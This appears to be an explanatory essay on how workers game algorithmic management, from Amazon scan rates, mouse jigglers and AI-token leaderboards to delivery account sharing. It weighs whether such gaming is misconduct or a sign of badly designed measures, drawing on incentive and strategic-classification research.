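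Some workers used a fake GPS app to clock in by phone before they arrived or clock out after they had left early. This got them paid for hours they did not work, which is closer to theft than having a neighbour scan for them while they use the toilet. Most of the other tricks keep stock moving and rates high, so Cheon and Erickson doubt that Amazon will try hard to stop them.

### Honest work that looks idle

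The same records penalise people who are not gaming anything. When a conveyor stops, the workers beside it have nothing to scan and their figures fall. Scanners sometimes log workers out while they are walking to an item, and they find out only when they arrive. One interviewee worked for an hour that the system recorded as a break. Training new staff and restocking stations involve few or no scans, so somebody has to enter a code by hand to explain the gap. A trainer told Cheon that without the code, "as far as the computer can tell", she is doing nothing.

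Workers who want a record corrected have to persuade a manager. Interviewees called this "bridging" dead time and said it worked better for workers the manager liked. The worker with the phantom break cleared it up easily and credited a decent relationship with management. Another said managers sometimes replied that the gap was the worker's own fault and gave a verbal warning. At JFK8, the guidance required managers to involve human resources before issuing discipline for time off task. Workers could appeal some decisions, but they still had to account for minutes they might barely remember.

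Managers can also edit the records for their own benefit. One measure of a manager's performance is throughput per hour, the total volume handled divided by the total hours worked. A worker said that managers "hide hours in the system" to avoid a bad figure. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput is 100 an hour. Hiding ten of those hours raises it to 111. This is a single worker's claim, but a manager who can correct the data may also have a reason to falsify it.

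### What Amazon says about quotas

In June 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million, alleging that it had not given workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed. Fortune (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "we don't have fixed quotas" and that Amazon judges individuals over a long period, relative to the whole site's performance. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024), the company says its expectations are flexible and also account for experience and safety.

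The Senate committee called this a word game. Hundreds of workers had described speed requirements, and committee staff saw a whiteboard listing expected rates when they toured a Maryland warehouse. Both sides may be describing the same system. A target that moves with the site's average is not fixed, but a worker can still face discipline for missing it.

When a warehouse compares workers with one another, gaming can harm colleagues as well as Amazon. Suppose that nine pickers each handle 300 items an hour and a tenth reaches 500 by virtual picking. The average rises to 320, which puts the nine honest pickers 6% below it. One of Cheon's interviewees said that managers could treat even 99.6% of the expected rate as underperformance, so the nine could get into trouble.

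Amazon denies that it monitors individual workers in Europe. Members of the European Parliament visited warehouses in Germany and Poland in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026) reports that management repeated the denial while workers described continually rising targets. One visiting member saw a countdown in seconds start on a screen after each scan, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen den Countdown* (2026). At the Dortmund warehouse, the delegation heard that missing a performance target led only to neutral feedback talks. The head of the works council there replied that German law does not allow the partly automated warnings that Amazon issues in some other countries, but that workers take the talks seriously. Managers would probably need figures for individual workers to hold such talks.

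### Keeping the mouse moving

Office work doesn't produce parcels to count, so some employers measure computer activity instead. Their software records mouse movements and keystrokes and turns them into a score or a status such as "active" or "away". Movement counts as work and stillness as idleness. This is less reliable than counting warehouse scans, which usually mean that an item has moved, because a mouse can move all day without anyone doing anything useful.

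Workers can buy a "mouse jiggler", a device that moves the mouse or sends the computer signals as if it had moved. *Mouse jiggling, email scheduling and unnecessary meetings* (Cawley, 2026) lists it among the tricks that remote workers allegedly use to look busy. In June 2024 Bloomberg reported that the American bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity. The bank gave this reason in regulatory filings, without specifying the method or whether the employees had been working from home. A worker who uses a jiggler could be asleep or could be reading a long report on paper.

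In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes signing up in late 2025 as a contractor for a company that pays people to produce and check training data for AI. Contractors had to install software that tracked their time and scored their productivity. The score fell when the mouse was still for more than a few seconds, and anyone who scored below 65% risked being put on a list that restricted their access to work. But the job often involved reading long passages or watching videos for small details. If the score was the share of time with some mouse movement, a contractor who left the mouse still for more than 35% of a task would score below 65%.

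Salomons got into the habit of sliding the mouse slowly around the desk while reading and moving it between typed sentences. This misled the software, although Salomons really was working. Salomons also stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or video, because they would lower the score "no matter how well I did the work". The company could in principle have detected the mouse movements, but a contractor who declines a reading task looks like one who prefers other work. The tasks that most needed attention would then go to people who cared less about the score or were better at faking it.

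Some tasks also had timers. In a later instalment, Salomons writes that the software could pass a task to someone else when the time ran out, even if a few more seconds would have produced a better answer. This is one person's account of an unnamed company, so we can't tell from it how many contractors reacted the same way. But anyone under that score would have had the same incentive, and the hurried answers may also harm the AI systems that learn from them.

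### Using AI to look as if one uses AI

Employers have recently started to measure how much their staff use AI, and employees have gamed that too. In 2026 Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and ranked them by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running an internal AI tool on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

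Amazon scrapped its AI token leaderboard in May, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a senior vice-president telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," and reports that Meta dropped similar tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* describes guidelines that Amazon published for its engineers in October, which warn that using more tokens does not mean delivering more value.

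These reports show that people inflated their figures, but not by how much. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures the inflation using the text of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to its AI assistant. Only 14.8% of staff tried the assistant in its first month, March 2025. The company then ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

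The order did get people to try the tool, and another 31.2% of employees used it for the first time in April. But among those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of queries as low quality, meaning that the query exactly repeated one the same employee had sent that month, or that a language model classified it as personal or unrelated to work. A few of these probably weren't gaming, since people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer. But an employee could easily avoid being counted by rewording a pointless question about work, so the true share of gaming may be higher.

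In July the company cut the target from 200 to 100 after complaints that it took too long to meet. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target until at least December, often because local managers did not realise the change was binding. The researchers could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. About nine-tenths of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries, and the number of useful ones hardly changed.

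Sales staff in the branches that switched also sold 7% more. Gong and colleagues suggest that people had been wasting time on the quota, but the time saved seems too small to explain the increase. Even dropping 100 pointless one-minute queries a month would save a salesperson less than two hours, whereas 7% of a working month is about 11 hours. Perhaps the end-of-month rush to meet the quota had interfered with closing sales, or people used the assistant better without a quota to fill. The branches that switched may also have differed from the others in some other way, although sales in both groups had followed the same trend before the change.

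## The view that gaming is misconduct

People who see gaming as misconduct point to cases where it harms someone other than the worker or employer. Fortune's *Uber Drivers Are Committing ‘Vomit Fraud’ to Pocket Cleanup Fee* (2018) reported on drivers who falsely claimed that a passenger had been sick in the car and kept the cleaning fee the passenger was charged. The Chinese employees who repeated queries to fill a quota, by contrast, mostly wasted their own time and their employer's.

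Defenders of enforcement say that workers accepted rules against gaming when they signed up. They can also argue that software that applies the same rules to everyone is fairer than a supervisor with favourites.

### Who pays besides the employer

Many tricks move money or trouble from one person to another. Log-offs and refused orders make customers pay more or wait longer, while faked locations and dodged picking routes leave other workers worse off. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) quotes a delivery-platform manager who said the company takes gaming seriously because "somebody else is losing out".

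This argument applies even if the platform is a bad employer. An underpaid courier may have a real grievance against the company, but the courier who loses the order is underpaid too and had no part in setting the pay.

### Someone else behind an approved account

The risk to outsiders is greatest when workers share accounts. A platform checks a person's identity and record, and its software then treats whoever is logged in as that person, so someone who could not pass the checks can work under another person's name. ABC News' *DoorDash steps up driver ID checks after traffic safety complaints* describes unapproved drivers paying approved ones for access to their accounts.

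In 2019 Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private hire firms, refused to renew Uber's licence. A change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers upload their photos to other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers as though they were the booked driver. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* counts at least 14,000 such trips, all uninsured. Some of the drivers had no licence, and TfL had revoked the licence of one of them. On appeal, Uber admitted mistakes but said that only 24 drivers were responsible, according to TaxiPoint's *UBER LONDON LICENCE APPEAL*. On that figure, each driver made almost 600 trips on average, so a few people can put many passengers at risk.

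A case in Singapore is less clearly about safety. In November 2026, prosecutors there charged five men over borrowed delivery accounts (Tan, 2026, *5 charged over offences involving illegal food delivery work*). One man, who had a work pass for carpentry, allegedly made 2,321 foodpanda deliveries on someone else's account in about five months. Nothing in the report suggests that a customer was harmed. The main charges concern work passes, though one man is also charged with conspiring to cheat foodpanda.

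DoorDash defends its identity checks by saying that people expect it to know who is at their door. According to DoorDash's *Our commitment to maintaining a safe and trusted platform*, more than 100,000 couriers a week have to take a selfie, which the company compares with their identity document. In 2024 DoorDash said it was blocking an average of 4,600 attempts a week by people it had already removed for breaking its verification rules, and that monthly deactivations of "inauthentic" accounts had more than doubled in a year. Stricter checks would raise these figures even if account sharing stayed the same, so they measure DoorDash's enforcement rather than how many accounts strangers were using.

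British platforms had a weaker claim to be protecting customers, because their own contracts let couriers send a substitute whom the company did not check. Retail Systems' *UK government urges delivery platforms to end account sharing* reports the government's complaint that neither the platform nor the customer knew whether the substitute had been vetted. *Home Office agrees deal with food couriers to combat illegal working* (Moss, 2025) reports that Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats agreed with the Home Office in July 2025 to catch more account sharers. Under the deal, Just Eat moved from monthly to daily identity checks, according to Verdict Foodservice.

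The law has also changed since then. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, since 1 October 2026 a British delivery platform can count as the employer of a courier's substitute when the authorities check the right to work. Howes Percival's *Right to work checks are expanding from 1 October 2026* puts the maximum penalty at £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat. Platforms now have their own financial reason to find out who is delivering the food.

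### The rules workers accept

Uber tells British drivers on its *Fraud activities* page that they can lose their accounts for faking GPS data, taking a much longer route than necessary, creating false accounts, claiming unwarranted cleaning fees or accepting trips they do not intend to complete. A single offence can lead to permanent deactivation, though drivers normally get up to two warnings. Uber says that software only flags suspicious accounts, that a specialised team reviews each case, and that the company never deactivates an account automatically.

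Uber's practice may differ elsewhere. In Lagos, fake GPS apps had led to wrong fares for passengers, and an undated Uber notice to drivers there describes "automated rules" that issue warnings and permanently deactivate accounts.

Most of these rules are easy to understand. A driver does not need to know how Uber allocates trips to know that sending a false location is dishonest. Contractors are also free to choose their hours and turn down work, and a platform can reasonably say that in return it expects them to report truthfully what they did.

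The case for uniform rules rests on how supervisors use discretion. Amazon workers told Cheon that managers were more willing to explain away idle time for people they liked. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) found a similar problem in data from 244 firms. Sales managers close to their own quota had a personal reason to keep poor performers or lower those workers' targets, presumably because a weak seller still brings in more than a vacant position. Benson estimates that this motive, which software applying a fixed rule would not have, explains 13–15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

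A uniform rule can also protect workers. According to Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), the company excludes ratings from a driver's average if the passenger complained about the price, traffic or a bad map. Drivers benefit whether or not they are on good terms with a supervisor. But Benson's managers were bending the rules in favour of weak performers, who might well have preferred a selfish manager to an impartial program. People also still set the software's rules and decide when to enforce them.

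### What platforms punish, absorb and ignore

Between July 2023 and April 2024, Dasgupta and colleagues held 37 interviews with 17 managers who make those decisions. Together, the managers had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms, in jobs ranging from machine learning and pricing to operations and public affairs. Twelve still worked for a platform, and five had left within the previous two years. Most people the researchers approached did not take part, and the platforms' internal procedures remained confidential, so the study relies on the accounts of the minority who agreed to talk.

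The managers sorted workers' tactics into three groups.

| Managers' label | Tactics | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Faking GPS locations; renting, swapping or duplicating accounts; triggering surge pricing | New app versions, facial recognition, caps on fees |
| Fraud | Arranging fake orders with restaurants; collecting food and not delivering it | Handover codes, risk scores, warnings and blocks |
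| Industrial action | Striking; refusing orders or logging off together in protest | Talks at some firms; showing customers fewer restaurants; pausing software updates |

Uber's published rules list fake GPS locations and false accounts as fraud, but the managers classed both as gaming. They tended to call a trick gaming when other couriers lost out and fraud when the company lost money. In one fraud, a courier posed as a customer, ordered from a cooperating restaurant, collected the food and then cancelled. The platform had to pay the restaurant for the meal, and the restaurant gave the courier a share.

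Some platforms ignored fraud when enforcement would have slowed their growth. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of the fraud but "nobody cared about it because we were growing business". Another described friction between fraud teams and the heads of national operations, who had growth targets to meet. A third said that a healthy business would have less than 1% fraud, but didn't specify whether this meant a share of orders or of money.

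Strikes cost platforms little. One manager called the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day "peanuts", putting it at about 13,000 without naming the currency. If too few couriers are available, the software can remove busy restaurants from the app so that customers don't place orders nobody will deliver. Managers worried more about the company's reputation, and some were willing to negotiate.

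One manager described penalties for individual offences that escalate from a notice to a warning, a temporary block and finally a permanent one. Another platform blocked couriers for a couple of hours whenever its system detected something suspicious, and took bonuses away from repeat offenders. The manager there said that gaming and fraud fell remarkably.

The clearest figure comes from a platform that introduced a two-digit code to confirm handovers. A manager said the share of orders that couriers marked as delivered without handing over the food fell from about 2% to about 0.2%. Some of that drop may not reflect dishonest couriers, since the code also prevents honest mix-ups and false claims by customers that nothing arrived. The code also takes every courier a little extra time at the door.

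Other countermeasures harmed honest couriers more. The same platform stopped raising the fee for an order at £45, which limited earnings even for couriers who had never refused an order to push up the price. Faked locations led to closer tracking of people who had never faked one. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who find loopholes are unwittingly testing the system for the company, which then closes the loopholes. Defenders of enforcement can count these restrictions as another harm that gaming does to colleagues, although the platform chooses remedies that affect everyone.

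### What timed sales cost a software company

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) is one of the few studies to estimate the financial cost of gaming. It examines salespeople at a large vendor of business software. Their commission rate rose with the amount they sold in a quarter. A summary of an earlier draft, *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007), gives typical rates of 5% on sales of $500,000, 8% on $1 million and up to 25% on $8 million.

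Suppose a seller has two $600,000 deals and the commission rate applies to everything sold in the quarter. Closing one deal in each of two quarters earns the seller 5% of $1.2 million, or $60,000. If the seller offers the second customer 15% off to sign early, both deals fall in one quarter and the commission is 8% of $1.11 million, or $88,800. The company loses $90,000 in revenue and pays the seller an extra $28,800.

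According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, Larkin had data on close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, worth around $350,000 each on average. For each deal, he calculated how closing it a quarter earlier or later would have changed the seller's earnings. He then estimated how much extra discount sellers gave to close deals in the quarter that suited them. The mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue, about as much as it paid in commissions, according to the earlier summary. Larkin also checked whether the company was charging different customers different prices, and found that this did not explain the result.

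The estimate covers the cost of the gaming, not of the whole bonus scheme. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, notes that the scheme may also make people work harder, and suspects that experienced sellers would treat any replacement as a pay cut.

Gaming the commission scheme is only partly comparable with gaming an algorithmic manager. People designed the scheme, and the sellers could negotiate prices, whereas couriers cannot offer a customer a discount. But any threshold gives workers a reason to move work across it, whether a person or a program calculates the pay. A driver who needs a few more trips for a bonus therefore has the same incentive, but there is no reason to expect a similar percentage loss.

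### Does the argument cover all gaming?

The sellers' customers got cheaper software, so the employer bore this well-measured loss. Other sales gaming does hurt customers. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) includes falsified data and fake customers among the tactics that can damage customer relationships. Some warehouse and office tricks, such as the Amazon stower's batch of ten scans, hurt nobody outside the company and may not hurt the company either.

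An employer's loss still matters, and it would be odd to excuse a faked clock-in just because the victim is a company. But when only the employer loses, the charge of misconduct depends much more on whether the worker broke a rule they had really agreed to.

It is often doubtful that workers knowingly and freely agreed to a platform's rules. In Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, twelve organisations ask delivery platforms for a public register of the algorithms that manage workers and an explanation of each decision. Without these, a courier cannot know what they are agreeing to. Uber also warns on its British page that its guidelines "may change from time to time", and drivers who need the income have little choice but to accept the new version.

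Some rules are public but broad. Uber's community guidelines forbid acting with intent to "disrupt or manipulate the normal functioning" of the platform. This rule could cover a driver who goes offline to wait for a better fare, even though the app lets drivers go offline whenever they like. Uber says fraud at Seattle-Tacoma airport can include staying in the queue "for reasons other than accepting trips", which requires the company to guess why a driver is waiting.

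Platforms can reasonably reply that workers invent new tricks faster than anyone can write rules against them. One of the managers complained that whenever the company stopped one trick, "another door will open up". A detailed public account of how the software works could also help people cheat it. Workers also have ways to contest mistakes. British drivers get a reason for their deactivation and can ask for a review. DoorDash's *An Update on Our Work to Build Trust on Our Platform* admits that no system is perfect and promises a careful review of every appeal by a courier who fails an identity check.

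The reply works for deception. Nobody needs to see the code to know that they shouldn't borrow an identity or mark an undelivered meal as delivered, and the passenger in an uninsured car is at risk whatever the driver agreed with Uber. The reply is much weaker for choices the app offers, such as declining an order or logging off. These can hurt customers too, but a platform that wants to treat them as misconduct should say so clearly beforehand. The same applies to rules a company knowingly left unenforced while it was growing, since couriers who started then could reasonably have concluded that the company didn't mind.

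## The view that gaming shows a badly designed measure

The software salespeople Larkin studied gave discounts because their commission plan paid them to. Many economists and computer scientists would blame the plan, because a company that dismisses one seller but keeps the plan gives the next seller the same reason to discount. On this view, the designer should change the incentive before punishing people for responding to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) even defines gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give someone an unintended advantage.

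Drivers respond to incentives. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, studied an outage that hid the map of surge prices from some Uber drivers in ten cities. They estimate that seeing the map explained 10–60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. The drivers who logged off together at Reagan National were responding to the same surge prices that Uber wanted drivers to follow.

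### How strongly to reward a measure that workers can game

A small model, in the spirit of work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) and George Baker (1992), shows how gaming should affect what an employer pays. A worker chooses an amount *a* of real effort and an amount *g* of gaming. The software can't tell them apart, so it records *a + g* units and pays *b* dollars for each. Only real effort benefits the employer, by $1 a unit. Both activities get harder the more of them the worker does, and together they cost the worker

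a²/2 + g²/(2k)

where *k* is larger when gaming is easier. The worker therefore maximises

b(a + g) − a²/2 − g²/(2k)

Another unit of effort or gaming earns *b*. The extra effort costs *a* and the extra gaming costs *g/k*, so the worker stops at *a = b* and *g = kb*.

Pay only moves money from the employer to the worker, and the two can divide the gains however they like through a fixed salary. The best rate is therefore the one that leaves them with the largest total surplus, which is the value of the real work minus the cost of both activities:

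a − a²/2 − g²/(2k) = b − (1 + k)b²/2

This is largest when *b* = 1/(1 + *k*).

If gaming is impossible, *k* is zero, and the employer should pay the full $1 per unit. If gaming is as easy as working, *k* is 1, and the employer should pay 50 cents, which leaves a surplus of 25 cents. Keeping the rate at $1 would reduce the surplus to zero, because the worker would do $1 worth of real work at a cost of 50 cents in effort and another 50 cents in gaming.

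Cutting the rate does not make the records more accurate, because gaming accounts for a share *k*/(1 + *k*) of recorded units at every rate, or half of them when *k* is 1. But the waste from gaming is proportional to the square of the rate, so halving the rate cuts that waste by three-quarters and real effort by only half.

The threat of a warning or dismissal gives workers a reason to raise their numbers, just as money does. When the Chinese medical-device company halved its quota of AI queries, pointless queries fell but useful ones hardly did. The model predicts a worse result, with real work falling in the same proportion as gaming.

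The model can also include harm to other people. If each unit of gaming costs a customer or colleague *h* dollars, the best rate falls to (1 − *hk*)/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 1 and *h* is 50 cents, the best rate is 25 cents rather than 50. Defenders of enforcement cite such harm as a reason to punish workers, but it is also a reason to reward the measure less. But an employer that doesn't bear the harm may ignore it and set the rate too high.

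### Why a stricter threshold burdens honest workers

Algorithmic managers often set a threshold, such as DoorDash's minimum customer rating, instead of paying for each unit. Hardt and colleagues model such rules as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on recorded facts about them, called features. Contestant sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change those features. Jury wants to judge people by their original features, so it anticipates Contestant's response when choosing the rule. Computer scientists call this strategic classification.

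Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with more books do better. Parents who learn of this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. A school that knows what books cost could then require more of them.

A delivery platform can respond the same way. Suppose it wants to give priority to couriers whose true on-time rate is at least 90%. Priority is worth $50 to a courier, and each percentage point costs $10 to fake, so anyone less than five points below the threshold will fake the difference. The platform has 100 couriers, whose true rates are spread evenly from 80% to 100%.

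| Threshold | Couriers below 90% who get priority | Couriers above 90% who have to fake | Total cost to those above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 0 | $0 |
| 92% | 15 | 10 | $100 |
| 95% | 0 | 25 | $625 |

With a 95% threshold, the platform gives priority to exactly the right couriers. But the only couriers still gaming the measure are ones the platform wanted to reward, and a courier with a true rate of 92% who refuses to cheat loses priority.

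Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost to deserving people the social burden. They assume that people pay more the further they improve their apparent chances, and that looking worse is free. They prove that if an institution makes its decisions more accurate by allowing for gaming, the social burden must rise. The most accurate threshold puts the heaviest burden on deserving people, so they argue that institutions should usually choose a lower one. In the example, raising the threshold from 90% to 92% keeps out ten undeserving couriers and costs deserving ones $100. Raising it further to 95% keeps out another 15 but costs deserving couriers another $525.

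The burden also falls unevenly. Some couriers might have to pay $20 to fake a point rather than $10, perhaps because they aren't in the group chats where couriers share tricks, so they would fake at most two and a half points. With a 95% threshold, a courier in this group with a true rate of 91% loses priority, while an equally punctual colleague with better contacts keeps it. Milli and colleagues show that such gaps between groups widen as the institution becomes more accurate. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a way to train a rule that trades some accuracy for better social outcomes.

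### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

A designer can also give less weight to whatever is easiest to fake. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this with 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and some borrowers learn which habits raise their borrowing limit. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred about them.

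The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants received a flat payment and used their phones as usual. In others the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that people would increase a behaviour by the payment divided by how hard the behaviour is to change, which is the same as *g = kb* in the small model. They estimated that an extra cent per text would lead an average participant to send about 29 more texts a week, but an extra cent per call would lead to only about two more calls. Average call length was almost impossible to change.

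The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use made them look like high earners. The standard rule used only the correlations between income and phone use in ordinary weeks. It paid 0.63 cents for each call made, took off 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The manipulation-robust rule also used the measured costs of faking. It paid almost as much for each call made (0.54 cents) but took off only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It also dropped the payment for texts received and took off 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

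The researchers randomly assigned rules for income and several other characteristics, including intelligence. Some participants saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out their earnings, while others learned only which characteristic the app was estimating. The researchers then compared each payment with what the person would have earned based on their true characteristic.

| Rule | Participants who saw the formula? | Typical error in payment |
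|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | $3.78 |
| Standard | Yes | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | Yes | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula increased errors by 23% under the standard rule but only 9% under the robust rule. Among people who saw the formula, the robust rule's errors were 11% smaller than the standard rule's. For income alone the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

Neither rule was accurate. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. So the experiment shows that allowing for gaming can improve a weak measure, but not that it can produce a good one. Participants also had only a few dollars at stake and, according to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, received a different challenge each week. Workers whose jobs depend on a score would have more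 reason to game it and much more time to learn how.

Many companies instead wait for people to game a rule and then retrain it on the new data. In simulations based on the Kenyan experiment, the retrained rule came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. In another simulation, where gaming did a lot of damage, the retrained rule was still alternating between two bad versions after 1,000 rounds.

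### Pay that removes the gain from refusing trips

Ride-hailing platforms have a more direct option, because they set the pay that drivers respond to. Uber used to multiply drivers' fares during a surge. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, explain why this encouraged drivers to refuse short trips. Their theory informed the method Uber adopted instead, and Nazerzadeh has worked for the company.

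Suppose a driver normally earns 50 cents a minute and never has to wait for a trip. A surge doubles fares but will end in ten minutes, and each trip pays the rate that applied when it began. The driver can take either a ten-minute trip followed by 50 minutes of work at the normal rate, or a single hour-long trip.

| Surge pay | Ten-minute trip, then ordinary work | One-hour trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fare doubled | $10 + $25 = $35 | $60 |
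| $17.50 added to fare | $22.50 + $25 = $47.50 | $47.50 |

With doubled fares, a driver who turns down the short trip and quickly gets the long one earns up to $25 more. A flat bonus removes that gain. It costs the platform no more than doubling fares does if half the trips are short and half are long.

The flat bonus stops working if the surge lasts the whole hour. Doubled fares would then pay $60 for either six short trips or one long trip, while the bonus would bring the pay to $135 for the short trips and $47.50 for the long one, so drivers would refuse long trips instead. Garg and Nazerzadeh find that a flat bonus works better when surges are short and rare, and multiplied fares work better when surges last. They also prove that if surges are lucrative enough, no way of paying for ordinary trips will make drivers accept all of them, because drivers earn more by waiting for the surge.

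The researchers tested the theory on records of about 503,000 trips that 3,811 drivers made in early 2017 for RideAustin, a Texas nonprofit whose surge pricing multiplied fares. For each trip, they compared the driver's earnings over the next 90 minutes with those of another free driver nearby. At high surge levels, drivers would often have earned more by refusing short trips. When the researchers recalculated the same trips with a flat bonus, short trips during high surges became worth about $15 an hour more. This simulation assumed that drivers would have behaved the same way under either system.

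Airport queues give drivers another reason to refuse. At O'Hare in Chicago, a short trip pays $10–20 and a long one about $60. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms*, point out that a driver at the front of the queue who declines a trip gets another offer within seconds. If twelve drivers each take ten seconds to turn down the same short trip, the passenger has waited two minutes and may well cancel. The platform could force drivers to accept, but then a driver who has queued for two hours might get a $9 trip.

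Castro and colleagues propose offering each trip to a random driver in a group at the front of the queue, for example the first ten. If that driver declines, the offer goes to a random driver in the next group, and so on. Under this scheme, a driver near the front who declines has only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the next trip. If requests arrive every ten seconds, the average wait for another offer rises from 10 seconds to 100. Drivers further back have a reason to accept lower-paying trips, because doing so lets them skip the rest of the queue.

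Drivers can see the fare and decline without penalty. Castro and colleagues prove that, in their model, no other system that gives drivers those freedoms would bring the platform more net revenue. In simulations with Chicago data, the randomised queue also completed more trips than an ordinary one and raised drivers' earnings.

Food-delivery platforms have a related problem when they raise the pay for an order after each refusal, as DoorDash appeared to do during #DeclineNow. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (Ma, Ma and Romero, 2026) shows that this can send the job to the wrong courier. If the nearest courier turns down $5, one further away may accept $10, and the customer waits longer. The paper recommends that platforms still ask the nearest courier first, but base the first offer on how good the alternatives are.

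Suppose a delivery is worth $20 and a courier's private cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. If a second courier is equally close, Ma and colleagues' formula gives a first offer of $10. If the second courier would spend $6 more on travel, the first offer rises to about $15. However, the formula assumes that each courier gets one offer and accepts it if it covers their costs. Couriers who jointly decline offers to push up the price do not fit that assumption, so the formula might not have stopped #DeclineNow.

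### What the designer has to know

All these remedies depend on knowing how workers will respond, and finding out can be expensive. Björkegren and colleagues ran weeks of experiments to measure how hard each behaviour was to fake. They also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond, but the predictions correlated only weakly with the experimental results (0.30). An employer that wanted such figures for warehouse scans might have to pay some workers to game the system.

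In the small model, underestimating gaming is worse than overestimating it. If the employer thinks *k* is 0.25 when it is 1, it sets the rate at 80 cents and loses 36% of the surplus it could have had. If it makes the opposite mistake, it sets the rate at 50 cents and loses only 14%. An employer that isn't sure how easily workers can game a measure should therefore lean towards rewarding it less.

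Even a designer with perfect information may be unable to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of faking has a simple structure, like the price of extra books. They also proved that for costs in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal. This difficulty matters more for a score built from hundreds of behaviours than for one pay rate.

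How hard it is to game a measure also changes as workers learn. A printer on a cart or an app like Para can suddenly make a difficult trick easy. In the model, if a new trick raises *k* from 0.25 to 1 while the rate stays at 80 cents, the surplus falls from 40 cents to 16. Research on strategic classification usually assumes that people respond individually, but workers also act in groups. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that change their data together to steer software that learns from it. It proves that the success each group can count on depends on its size and on whether other groups want the same outcome. The results are theoretical, but a designer who measures only individual responses could miss this kind of gaming.

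Some employers want things that no record captures well. Holmström and Milgrom were especially concerned with jobs in which the employer can measure one task but not another. If both compete for the worker's time, rewarding the measured task leaves less time for the other. The company that hired Salomons, for example, could not have learned from mouse movements who was reading carefully, however it weighted them. It could have stopped scoring reading tasks and paid a flat rate, accepting that some people would do less. The small model probably makes flat pay look worse than it is, because taken literally it implies that a worker on a flat rate would do nothing, while many people on fixed salaries work hard out of pride, habit or hope of promotion.

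Enforcement can also be better than redesign in this model. If a check reduced *k* from 1 to 0.25, the employer could raise the rate from 50 to 80 cents, and the surplus would grow from 25 to 40 cents. The check would be worthwhile if it cost less than 15 cents, including any trouble it caused honest workers. The two-digit handover code that Dasgupta and colleagues heard about might well cost less than that. And changing a driver's pay would not make it safe for someone without a licence to borrow an account.

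### Whose goal the measure serves

In the small model, the employer's goal counts as the purpose of the job. The same is true in the threshold example, where the platform decides who deserves priority. Milli and colleagues consider the burden on the people being judged, but they also let the institution define which decisions are correct.

A pay system can remove every reason to refuse a trip and still pay as little as drivers will accept. In an appendix, Garg and Nazerzadeh suppose that the platform wants to maximise its profit. It then pays drivers only what they could earn elsewhere, because it can scale all fares down without changing which trips are worth refusing. In practice, they note, platforms pass on a share of what riders pay. Their method works equally well, they add, for other goals such as the welfare of everyone involved, but the platform still has to choose the goal.

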